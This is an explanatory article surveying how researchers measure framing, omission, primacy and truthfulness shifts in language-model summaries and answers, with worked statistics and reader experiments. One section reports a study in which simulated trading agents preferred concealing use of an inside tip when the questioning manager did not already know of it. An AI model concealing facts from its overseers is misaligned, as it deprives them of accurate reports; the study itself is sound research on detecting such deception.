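# Measuring Systematic Distortions in Language-Model Text: Framing, Omission and Shifts in Truthfulness

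## What counts as a distortion and what it is measured against

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. People use these models to summarise reports, rewrite drafts and answer questions. Their output sometimes differs from the source text, or from the facts, in ways the user did not request. Researchers in computational linguistics, psychology and communication studies try to measure those differences and find out whether they lean in one direction.

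Outright falsehoods are only part of the problem. Take an invented report by a town council:

> The town ran a bus lane on Mill Road for six months. Average bus journeys fell from 21 minutes to 18. Roadworks on a parallel street ended in the same period and may explain part of the gain. Eleven of the road's 40 shops reported lower takings and 29 reported no change. The council votes in May.

And an invented summary of it:

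> Bus journeys on Mill Road fell by 14 per cent during six months with a bus lane. Most shops reported no change in takings. The council votes in May.

Every sentence of the summary follows from the report, but someone who reads only the summary will probably conclude that the lane works and hurts nobody. Someone who reads the report will be unsure about both.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true. Yi's example is a post with accurate American poverty figures. It encouraged readers to credit Donald Trump's policies with a fall in poverty and blame Joe Biden's for a rise, but gave little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected those figures. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a similar effect in news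 previews, which can mislead by omitting a critical condition even if they contain nothing false.

A distortion is a change in content, emphasis or accuracy that was not part of the task. It is systematic if it recurs in one direction across many texts, so it does not average out.

### From one text to many

To measure a distortion, a researcher picks some property of a text and a rule m that turns it into a number: the share of true statements, say, or how positive the tone is. The distortion of item i is then

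d_i = m(output_i) − m(reference_i)

where the reference is whatever the output ought to match. For Mill Road, let m count the reservations about the bus lane. The report has two (the roadworks and the 11 shops) and the summary has none, so d = −2.

The subtraction has the same form as *measurement error* in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which defines it as a measured value minus a reference value. In JCGM's terms, the systematic part of the error stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. The random part varies unpredictably, and JCGM says its expected value is usually assumed to be zero. With language models, repeating the measurement usually means running different texts through the same model.

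Four statistics summarise a set of d values. The share changed is the fraction of items where d is not zero. The mean signed shift is the average of all the d values, with their signs kept. The ratio of upward to downward changes is the number of items that moved up divided by the number that moved down, regardless of how far they moved. The excess over a human baseline is the model's figure minus the figure for people doing the same task.

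If a model summarises 100 texts, and 12 summaries come out more positive than their sources, 8 more negative and 80 the same, the share changed is 20 per cent. Scoring each change as +1 or −1 gives a net shift of (12 − 8)/100, or 4 points upward. The ratio of upward to downward changes is 1.5. If people summarising the same texts had produced 11 upward and 8 downward changes, the model's excess would be one point on both the share changed and the net shift.

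The net shift and the ratio of upward to downward changes can both show whether a distortion is systematic, but they can disagree. Twelve slight upward changes and eight drastic downward ones give a ratio of 1.5 but a negative mean. The share of texts changed doesn't show whether a model leans in one direction, because a model that pushed 50 texts up and 50 down by equal amounts would have changed all of them and still have no lean. Comparison with a human baseline doesn't show this either, since the model and the humans may lean the same way by the same amount.

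Even a clear ratio may be due to chance. If each of the 20 changed summaries had gone up or down on the toss of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, so the invented case is no evidence of a systematic shift. With 1,000 texts and the same proportions, 120 would go up and 80 down, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about six times in a thousand.

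In *JANUS*, a benchmark for slanted but factual summaries, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) use a version of this test that takes the size of d into account. They compute d for each of 160 scenarios, flip the signs at random 200,000 times, and count how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. They also correct for the false positives expected from running 60 such tests.

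Real data show how much the result depends on the choice of statistic. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, classified source texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. Their main figure is the share of summaries classified differently from their sources, but they also list every transition, so the other statistics can be calculated. The figures are for GPT-3.5-turbo, which has long been superseded, so they only illustrate the method.

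| Set of summaries | More positive | More negative | Share changed | Net shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 12% | 8% | 20% | +4 points | 1.5 |
| Invented case without a lean | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| News interviews, Alessa and colleagues | 14.2% | 10.6% | 24.8% | +3.6 points | 1.3 |
| Product reviews, Alessa and colleagues | 7.9% | 8.1% | 16.0% | −0.2 points | 1.0 |

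The changes in the product reviews may not be pure noise, although they look like it. Of the 16 points of change, 11.3 are moves from positive or negative into neutral, and only 3.1 are moves out of neutral. If m measured the strength of feeling instead of its direction, the same summaries would show a marked downward shift. Some of that shift is built in, because a review that starts out positive has no higher category to move to. A finding of "no systematic distortion" therefore applies only to the property chosen for measurement.

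### Five references

The source text is the obvious reference for a summary or a rewrite, which is faithful if it agrees with the source and truthful if it agrees with the facts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction, using "factuality" for truthfulness, and notes that some earlier work treated the source itself as the facts, which makes the two indistinguishable. A text can be faithful without being truthful, or the reverse. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell; a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) has a category for such cases, which covers names and other details that are correct but that a reader could not infer from the source.

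Comparing a summary with its source can reveal omissions, changes of tone and exaggerated claims, but not errors in the source, which a faithful summary will repeat. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They counted a model's conclusion as too broad when it went beyond the original paper's, but did not assess whether the scientists' own generalisations were sufficiently supported by evidence.

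Using the facts as the reference requires a stand-in for them. *FActScore* (2023) splits a long answer into atomic claims, single checkable statements, and computes

score = supported claims / all claims

where "supported" means supported by a chosen body of knowledge such as Wikipedia. The score registers false additions and is blind to what is missing, so a model can raise it by writing less. It can also miss falsehood in the combination. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley", an ambiguous name, in which Wikipedia supports each claim separately. The paragraph scores 100 per cent and still misinforms anyone who reads it as an account of one man.

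Any revision changes something, so a human-written version is useful for showing how much change is normal, which neither the source nor an encyclopedia can show. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. Three models were given the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions moved the essays a little, in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction.

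Peters and Chin-Yee also measured models against people, comparing model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025, and the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in their summaries as in the experts'. The *Journal Watch* writers are unusually careful, though, and the researchers concede that the models might have looked better against summaries from a university press office.

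People also leave things out, which matters when their text is used as the standard of completeness. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models and human experts answered the same questions about research papers. Each model's answers included 51 to 69 items missing from the experts' answers. Nearly all of these items were in the papers: 51 of 51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62 of 69 for GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model. A scorer who treated the expert answers as complete would have counted all of these items as invented.

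Other models' outputs are a useful baseline when there is no source text and no agreed list of what an answer should contain. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) applied this method to questions about political figures. For 9 per cent of 310 figures, for example, GPT-4o left out a crime that 80 per cent of the models attributed to the person. Because the method detects only differences between models, it can't find an omission they all share, and if most of them repeat a false accusation, an accurate model scores worse for leaving it out. Models that write shorter answers also tend to score worse, whatever the reason for their brevity.

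The last reference is the same model's output under a different wording of the request. Giannouris and colleagues gave each of 12 models six fixed facts, three favourable and three adverse, about a subject such as an insurance plan. One prompt asked for a neutral summary. The other cast the model as an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to sign up. The models kept about 99 per cent of the facts under both prompts, but in all 12 the wording shifted significantly in the plan's favour under the second. One summary described a maximum annual cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Because only the prompt differs, the comparison isolates the prompt's effect, but it also cancels out any slant that the model has under both prompts.

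### The common instruments

Besides atomic claims, researchers use a few tools to compute m. One is an entailment test, which checks whether one text, if true, makes another true. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes FactCC, a classifier that labels each sentence of a summary as entailed by the source or not. The label is binary, so a slight overstatement and a complete invention can receive the same one. All three sentences about Mill Road should be labeled as entailed.

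An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists u and v are usually compared by their cosine similarity, (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to track how far and in which direction each essay's embedding moved. Alessa and colleagues compared each summary with each third of its source text. For GPT-3.5-turbo on product reviews, the average similarity was 0.848 with the opening third and 0.826 with the middle. Such measurements can show a systematic difference across many texts, but they don't identify the content responsible for it.

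For subtler properties, researchers often use a model judge, a second language model that labels or scores the first one's output. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two texts expressed a finding with more certainty. Model judges have biases, including favoring the text in one position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They then compared the judge with 129 people. The people agreed only weakly with one another, and the judge's rank correlation with their consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual.

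Raw agreement between a judge and a person flatters the judge when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Giannouris and colleagues checked 600 decisions on whether a given fact appeared in a given sentence. The judge and the human both marked "absent" 533 times and "present" 54 times, so p_o is 587/600, or 0.978. Because "absent" was so common, p_e is 0.819, which gives κ = 0.881. A judge that marked everything "absent" would have agreed with the human 89 per cent of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

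AUROC applies to detectors that give each text a score instead of a label. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen distorted text above a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two distorted texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three faithful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distorted text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not determine what score should trigger an alarm.

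### What nobody asked for, and what nobody meant

None of these instruments can show whether the task called for a change. A summary has to leave things out, so low coverage of a long report is not a fault in itself. It becomes one when the summary omits what the reader needed or when the omissions favour one side. Likewise, a more cheerful tone is not a fault if the user asked for it.

Some cases fall in between and are harder to classify. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase scientific findings and, separately, to rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. One Claude model altered the certainty of the findings in 48 per cent of its paraphrases and 75 per cent of its news versions. Neither request asked for stronger or weaker claims, but news writing has its own conventions about hedging, so a critic could reasonably argue that the model was following the genre it was given.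 The paraphrases are better evidence of distortion because that request gave the model no new genre to follow.

The insurance plan is a harder case because the enrolment programme asked for a summary that would win families over, but the family reading it did not. Giannouris and colleagues separate persuasion from distortion by asking human readers which summary would make someone more likely to sign up and which gave a better impression than the facts warranted. On the second question, 56 per cent of judgments picked the sales-oriented summary for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, compared with 14 per cent for the 25 pairs with the lowest. The score therefore measures something beyond salesmanship, at least at the extremes. Whether to call the result distortion or following instructions depends on whose request counts, and for a reader deciding about insurance it is distortion.

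"Unintended" can also mean unintended by the model, and an output proves very little about what the model intended. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, and a separate sampling step then draws one. Shkolnikov gave the model an equipment log and asked, for instance, whether it recorded more than five warnings, when it recorded seven. He read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before the sampler drew an answer. The model's "preference" here means only the answer with the higher probability.

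The models sometimes gave false answers even when they preferred the true one. The sampling rule left the false answer available in only 123 of 480 test states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those states about one response in five was false. Shkolnikov then replaced the sampler with a random selector that had no access to the truth or to the reader, and it returned the false answer about 53 per cent of the time. The resulting transcripts would look like lies, although nothing in the selection had anything to do with misleading anyone. Errors that all go in the same direction aren't evidence of an intent to mislead either, because when the right answer is "Yes", every error is a "No".

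Evidence about mechanism has to come from changing the circumstances. In a second experiment, a simulated trading agent had used an inside tip, and a manager asked about it. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The models' preference was therefore affected by whether the answer could mislead the manager, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

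## Human cognitive biases as models for the measurements

Framing, primacy and confirmation bias are terms from the psychology of human judgement, and researchers apply them to language models for two purposes. Some treat the model as the experimental subject and test whether its choices shift as people's do. Others use psychological findings about readers to try to predict how a model's text will affect them. The two approaches can give different results, because a model's choices might be stable under rewording while its summaries still sway readers.

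### The model as experimental subject

In psychology, a framing effect is a change in someone's choice caused only by the wording of logically equivalent options. The standard example is from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which people chose between two programmes against a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although C has the same outcome as A, and D the same as B.

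Tversky and Kahneman explain these choices by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving x lives is worth √x. The certain option is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so people take the certain option. If they count deaths instead, the certain option counts as a loss of √400, or 20, and the gamble as a loss of two-thirds of √600, or 16.3, so they gamble.

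Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families the same choice in two wordings. "Independent-agent" means that each copy of a model answers with no memory and no contact with other copies. The models had to vote for option A or B in an imaginary election. One prompt described the consequences for the individual: you survive if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and fewer than half do the same. The other described the consequences for the group: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives.

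Each model answered each prompt 20 times. Option B received 70 of 1,640 answers under the individual wording, or 4.3 per cent, and 1,128 of 1,640 under the group wording, or 68.8 per cent. The measure is

ΔP = P(B under the group wording) − P(B under the individual wording)

which comes to 64.5 percentage points. It was 100 points for the Mistral models, 85 for Llama and only 10 for DeepSeek. The totals include 98 and 166 replies that chose neither option. Without those, the shares are 4.5 and 76.5 per cent.

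The effect is too large to be noise, though counting 1,640 responses overstates the evidence. Wang and Zhang set the models' sampling to be nearly deterministic, so most of the 20 repeats probably give the same answer, and the real sample is closer to 82 models, many of them closely related. The two prompts also aren't perfectly equivalent. In the individual wording, whoever chooses A is explicitly guaranteed to survive, but in the group wording a reader has to infer this, and the outcome of an exact tie isn't stated. Some of the 64.5 points may therefore come from a difference in information. The disease problem has a similar weakness, since someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" isn't weighing the same option as someone who reads that 400 will die.

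Wang and Zhang also hypothesised that isolation amplifies framing effects. Every run was isolated, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, looked for framing effects in tests of social bias. They took a bias score from an existing benchmark and computed it separately for favourable and unfavourable wordings:

framing disparity = bias under favourable wordings − bias under unfavourable wordings

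BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. The measurement used BBQ items whose correct answer is "Unknown" because the scenario doesn't contain enough information. The score is zero if the model always answers correctly and positive if its guesses follow the stereotype. For questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with favourable wordings and 28.1 with unfavourable ones, a disparity of −41.4. Averaging the two scores gives 7.4, which would look like a mild stereotype and hide two strong tendencies in opposite directions.

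Across BBQ, bias was about twice as large under unfavourable wordings. But on a benchmark that counts harmful replies to open-ended requests, all eight of the main models did worse under favourable wordings, perhaps because safety training makes models wary of openly hostile language. Negative framing therefore doesn't always make models more biased.

### Does the same pattern mean the same cause?

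Wang and Zhang's results don't show that models have inherited human psychology, though some inheritance is plausible because models learn from human writing, which is full of human choices and arguments. The explanation of the disease problem depends on how people value gains and losses. The results don't show that a model values lives along a similar curve, and the voting game doesn't compare a gain with an equivalent loss. A model may simply have learned that mentions of everyone surviving tend to come before cooperative answers. With the disease problem itself, a model may also be reproducing the textbook result from accounts of the experiment in its training data.

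Wang and Zhang call their study observational and draw no causal conclusions about training methods. That caution applies to the differences between model families, which vary in size, data and training. But the researchers controlled the prompts, so the study does show that changing the prompt changed the answers.

A better test of a shared cause would be to check the theory's other predictions. For example, people who avoid gambling on a likely gain often gamble on a large but unlikely one, as buyers of lottery tickets do. If a model also showed this pattern with unfamiliar numbers and stories, the case for a shared cause would be stronger. A model that reproduced only the famous result would more likely have learned it from descriptions in its training text.

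The success of a remedy based on human psychology doesn't show that a model's bias has the same cause as a person's. Lim and colleagues based theirs on the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. Their method has the model consider the opposite wording, write fairness guidelines for itself and revise its first answer. This cut framing disparity on BBQ by 92 per cent and the bias score by 93 per cent, on average. But a program with no intuitions would also become more consistent if it had to consider both wordings before answering.

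For some practical purposes, the cause of a bias matters little. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tests 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research on seven models, including GPT-5.4. The models ranked products using comparison articles from the web, and the techniques shifted the rankings of all seven. Someone who asks such a model for the best magnesium supplement may get a recommendation slanted by an article they never saw.

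### From readers' biases to measures of text

Alessa and colleagues use human biases to predict how a text will affect its reader. They assume that readers have four biases and look for features of a model's output that would trigger them.

| Human bias | Assumed effect on the reader | Measure of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | A different tone leads to a different decision | Share of summaries whose tone differs from the source's |
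| Primacy | What comes first gets too much weight | Share of summaries closer to the source's opening than to its middle |
| Confirmation | A wrong answer that fits a belief strengthens it | Accuracy in telling true news from falsified news |
| Authority | A wrong answer from an apparent expert is convincing | The same accuracy |

For framing, GPT-4o-mini assigns the positive, negative and neutral labels, and the framing-change fraction φ is simply the share changed.

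For primacy, the researchers compare the summary's embedding similarity to the opening third of its source, s_b, with its similarity to the middle third, s_m. The primacy score is

ψ = summaries with s_b > s_m + 0.05 / all summaries

For confirmation and authority bias, the model judges a true news item and a negated version of it, in separate questions. Strict accuracy gives credit only if it gets both right:

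strict accuracy = pairs with the true item accepted and the false one rejected / all pairs

They also compare strict accuracy on news from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

The links between the biases and the measures are looser than the names suggest. Tversky and Kahneman's two descriptions had the same content, but a summary that changes a review's tone has usually dropped some of its content too. In psychology, primacy concerns the order in which a person encounters information, whereas ψ concerns which part of the source the model drew on, regardless of where that material appears in the summary. Strict accuracy is an ordinary accuracy score, so it doesn't depend on what the user believed beforehand or how much they trusted the model.

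### What the averages contain

The summaries came from four models that are small or old by current standards: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. They summarised 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, describes the reviews as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues later told peer reviewers that they had chosen the 1,000 longest. These averaged about 2,180 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they are not typical product reviews.

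For the news test, the three models other than GPT-3.5-turbo judged 2,700 items from 2016 to 2020 and 2,801 political items dated after the models' cutoffs, along with the negated versions.

The July version reports that summaries changed the source's tone in 21.86 per cent of cases and showed primacy bias in 5.94 per cent, and that models hallucinated on 57.33 per cent of questions about recent news. The first two figures are plain averages over the four models and two sets of texts. For tone, the net shifts look very different from the shares changed:

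| Model | Reviews: share changed | Reviews: net shift | Interviews: share changed | Interviews: net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | −0.2 points | 24.8% | +3.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | −1.5 points | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | +0.3 points | 22.1% | +1.9 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | −13.1 points | 26.2% | +6.6 points |

In the interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo moved 8.6 per cent of texts from neutral to negative and 11.2 per cent from negative to neutral. These changes make up most of its 24.8 per cent total, and they nearly cancel. Across 1,000 interviews, they amount to 86 changes against 112, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Phi-3-mini is the clear exception, because it moved 21.2 per cent of the reviews from positive to neutral. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About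 the Products You Buy* reports that the models tend to lean positive. They do in the interviews, mostly by small margins, but not in the reviews.

Labelling errors count as changes too. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, it was right 92 per cent of the time. Suppose that it mislabels 8 per cent of reviews and 8 per cent of summaries, independently, and that no summary actually changes the tone. The two labels will still differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

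2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7 per cent

of cases. Three of the four models had measured rates of 14.5 to 16.0 per cent on reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that confuses the labeller is likely to have a confusing summary, and the real contribution of error should then be smaller. Even so, I would not read much into a rate of 15 per cent on reviews.

The accuracy check also differed from the study's task, because GPT-4o-mini guessed a star rating, which the researchers converted into one of three classes, instead of choosing a class directly. The check did not include interviews or summaries.

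The paper's main example of a framing change shows how hard it is to label framing. A reviewer praises a Samsung tablet, complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and writes "I am returning the tablet". GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customisation options and the apps, lists the faults and includes the decision to return the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. One could just as well label the review negative, in which case the summary preserved its framing.

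The primacy score depends heavily on its threshold of 0.05, which Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer was a simple heuristic. GPT-3.5-turbo's review summaries are on average only 0.022 more similar to the opening than to the middle, which is less than half the threshold. In their significance tests, the average difference between opening and middle was well beyond chance for every model they tested, so the existence of a difference is much better established than the figure of 5.94 per cent.

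The difference may not be a fault. An opening often states the subject or the verdict, so a good summary should resemble it more than it resembles a digression in the middle. Alessa and colleagues argued that in an interview "all parts are equally valid". The area chair who oversaw the peer review disagreed, pointing out that there would then be no reason to summarise. A measure of coverage by position needs to account for how important each part of the source is, and ψ doesn't.

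### Where the 57.33 per cent comes from

In the July version's results, the three models correctly accepted 75, 35 and 9 per cent of true news items after their cutoffs. The average is 39.67 per cent, which leaves an error rate of 60.33 per cent, the figure in the later versions. No straightforward calculation from these results gives 57.33 per cent, so that figure was probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier run.

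"Hallucination" here thus means rejecting a true report, not inventing one, and errors on the falsified items don't count towards the figure. The prompt allowed only "True" or "False", so a model could not answer that it didn't know. Phi-3-mini rejected nearly everything, getting 9 per cent of the true items right and 98 per cent of the false ones. It contributes a 91 per cent "hallucination rate" to the average, although it almost never accepted a false story.

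The knowledge cutoff also matters less than the headline suggests. The same calculation gives an error rate of 54.67 per cent on true news from before the cutoff, less than six points below the rate for true news from after it.

Strict accuracy, which requires a model to judge both a statement and its negation correctly, is more informative. On recent news it was 21 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 15 for Llama-3.2-3B (13 in the paper's text, but 15 in its table) and 8 for Phi-3-mini. Tossing a coin for each item would get both right in 25 per cent of pairs. All three models did worse than that because, whatever they knew about the events, they tended to give the same verdict on a statement and its negation. Llama-3-8B accepted 75 per cent of the true items and rejected 42 per cent of the false ones, but got both right in only 21 per cent of pairs, so it must have accepted both versions in about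 54 per cent of pairs and rejected both in another 21 per cent.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports higher averages of 26.42 per cent for framing changes and 10.12 per cent for primacy. The increase comes entirely from two added models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. On interviews, Qwen changed the tone label in 45.9 per cent of cases and Gemma in 41.9 per cent, far more often than the older models did. The added models are newer, and Gemma is much larger, yet they scored worse on both measures, which is at least a reason not to assume that these changes will disappear as models improve.

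### The remedies

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce the three problems, from extra instructions in the prompt to changes in how the model chooses each word, but none worked everywhere. For tone, they single out weighted token decoding, which multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 before the model picks its next word. It cut framing changes in Llama-3-8B's review summaries from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent, but raised the primacy score from 7.0 to 18.4 per cent. It also raised framing changes on interviews from 21.9 to 24.9 per cent.

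Lowering the odds of negative words can itself slant a text. Suppose a model summarising a harsh review gives "poor" a 40 per cent probability of being the next word and "good" a 10 per cent probability. The adjustment takes "poor" from four times as likely as "good" to only 1.2 times as likely. In Llama-3-8B's review summaries the most common change was from positive to neutral, so suppressing negative words may well offset it. In the interviews the most common change was from negative to neutral, so the same adjustment should add to the distortion. Since φ counts changes in both directions equally, it could even fall while a new positive slant appeared.

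A plain instruction to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment lowered framing changes on interviews by about one point for each of the three models that received it. On reviews, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent and lowered Phi-3-mini's from 34.5 to 25.5.

Most attempts to reduce primacy bias increased it. Giving each third of the source an equal share of the summary raised Llama-3-8B's average similarity to all parts of the reviews from 0.843 to 0.910, but its primacy score also rose, from 7.0 to 15.1 per cent. Shuffling the source's sentences at random raised the score too, to 11.5 per cent. If the researchers compared the summaries of the shuffled text with the thirds of the original text, the openings must have contained sentences that any summary would resemble, because the model could not have favoured them for their position.

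Making the model label each verdict "high confidence" or "low confidence" was the most effective remedy for errors about recent news. Strict accuracy rose from 8 to 29 per cent for Phi-3-mini and from 15 to 23 for Llama-3.2-3B, but fell from 21 to 19 for Llama-3-8B. Only Phi-3-mini then exceeded the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. The labels were of little use with Llama-3-8B, which marked at least 98 per cent of its verdicts on recent news as high confidence. Telling the models their cutoff date lowered strict accuracy on recent news for all three.

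### Experiments on readers' decisions

In the July version, the researchers assumed that altered summaries influence people and left testing this for later. After a peer reviewer objected, they added an experiment comparing readers of the original reviews with readers of summaries that had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and the researchers chose the examples for their extreme changes in framing.

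Readers chose the product 83.7 per cent of the time after the altered summary and 52.3 per cent after the original review, in the figures given by Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more. The paper's abstract describes readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the 32 is a difference in percentage points between the rounded figures. In relative terms they were 60 per cent more likely. (Live Science also says that the models hallucinated 60 per cent of the time when asked about the products. That figure belongs to the news test.)

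If the two groups of choices were of equal size, the reported test statistic (χ² = 78) implies roughly 700 choices, or about ten per person. The test treats these choices as independent, which overstates the certainty, but a gap of 31 points would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounted for repeated choices by the same person.

The result is still weak evidence about the average summary. In the July data, all four models turned a neutral or negative review positive in about 4 per cent of cases. If every such case had the full effect and the other summaries had none, the average effect would be a little over one percentage point. The comparison also mixes tone with format, because even a faithful summary is shorter and smoother than a review. A third group reading faithful summaries would separate the two. ScienceBlog describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers.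 If that is right, the 52 per cent is close to what indifference would produce, and the experiment measured preference between products more than willingness to buy one.

A larger experiment varied the tone of the summary while keeping its structure. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentiment of Amazon's AI summaries feature by feature, so that praise for a camera's picture quality became concern about it. They asked 278 participants to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, again after either the AI summary or the customer reviews, and a third time after the other.

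The summaries moved both attitudes and purchase intentions in the expected direction, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. The net shift misses this asymmetry because it gives a change from neutral to negative the same weight as one from neutral to positive. A model that made equal numbers of both changes could have a net shift of zero and still leave its readers with a worse opinion of the products.

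The order of the sources mattered most. Participants anchored their judgement on whichever source they saw first, and only the customer reviews could shift a judgement that was already anchored. This supports the idea that readers give extra weight to what they read first. But the finding concerns where a whole summary appears on a page, and doesn't show that a summary that draws heavily on the opening of its source leads to different decisions.

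Wang and colleagues had also predicted that people would follow the AI summary over the reviews, especially when the two conflicted, but they found the opposite. This counts against a simple version of authority bias, in which readers defer to the machine as an expert. But participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking people whether they trust AI summaries is a poor way to find out whether the summaries affect them.

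The influence can also be beneficial. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias, such as reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it. Some participants had no AI advice, some could click to get it, some saw it automatically, and some received advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI advice could reduce the biases, but how well it worked depended on its design and on the bias.

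All of these experiments record what people say they would do, whereas *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* uses Amazon sales ranks. After Amazon introduced AI summaries, the sales ranks of products with low grades for review credibility improved by an average of 20 per cent, while the ranks of products sold by Amazon itself, which are much less open to manipulation, fell by about 10 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the summaries pick out keywords, and fake reviews are written in a way that makes their keywords easy to find. Other differences between the two groups of products could have contributed. If the explanation is right, φ could fail to detect the problem at all, because a summary that repeats the praise in fake reviews has the same tone as its source.

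## Truthfulness and how accuracy shifts between conditions

Truthfulness is harder to measure in a long answer than in a single statement, which either agrees with the facts or doesn't. A long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones, and the proportion can change when a user rewords the question or a developer retrains the model to sound friendlier.

### Scoring a long answer

Claim-level scores such as FActScore measure the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen body of evidence supports. A language model splits the answer into these claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. A search tool then retrieves passages from the evidence, and a human or machine judge decides whether they support the claim.

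Suppose a model answers a question about an invented novelist:

> Ada Brandt was born in Graz in 1931. She wrote nine novels and won the State Prize in 1968 for *The Salt Road*.

The passage about Brandt makes six claims: the place and year of birth, the number of novels, the prize, its year and the winning book. The reference encyclopedia lists eleven novels and a different winning book, so the score is 4/6, or 67 per cent. If the model had stopped after the first sentence, it would have scored 2/2, or 100 per cent. Padding the passage with three more claims, that Brandt was a person, was a writer and lived in the twentieth century, would also have raised the score, to 7/9, or 78 per cent.

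One remedy is to combine the supported share P with a measure of completeness, R, the number of supported claims divided by the number a useful answer should contain (capped at 1):

F = 2PR/(P + R)

If a useful answer needs six facts, the full answer has P = R = F = 0.67. The one-sentence answer has P = 1, R = 0.33 and F = 0.50, so it now ranks lower. But the ranking depends on how many facts someone decides are necessary. If two were enough, the short answer would rank higher again.

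Researchers now seldom rank leading models with FActScore, which used biographies, or TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They still use TruthfulQA to compare two versions of the same model.

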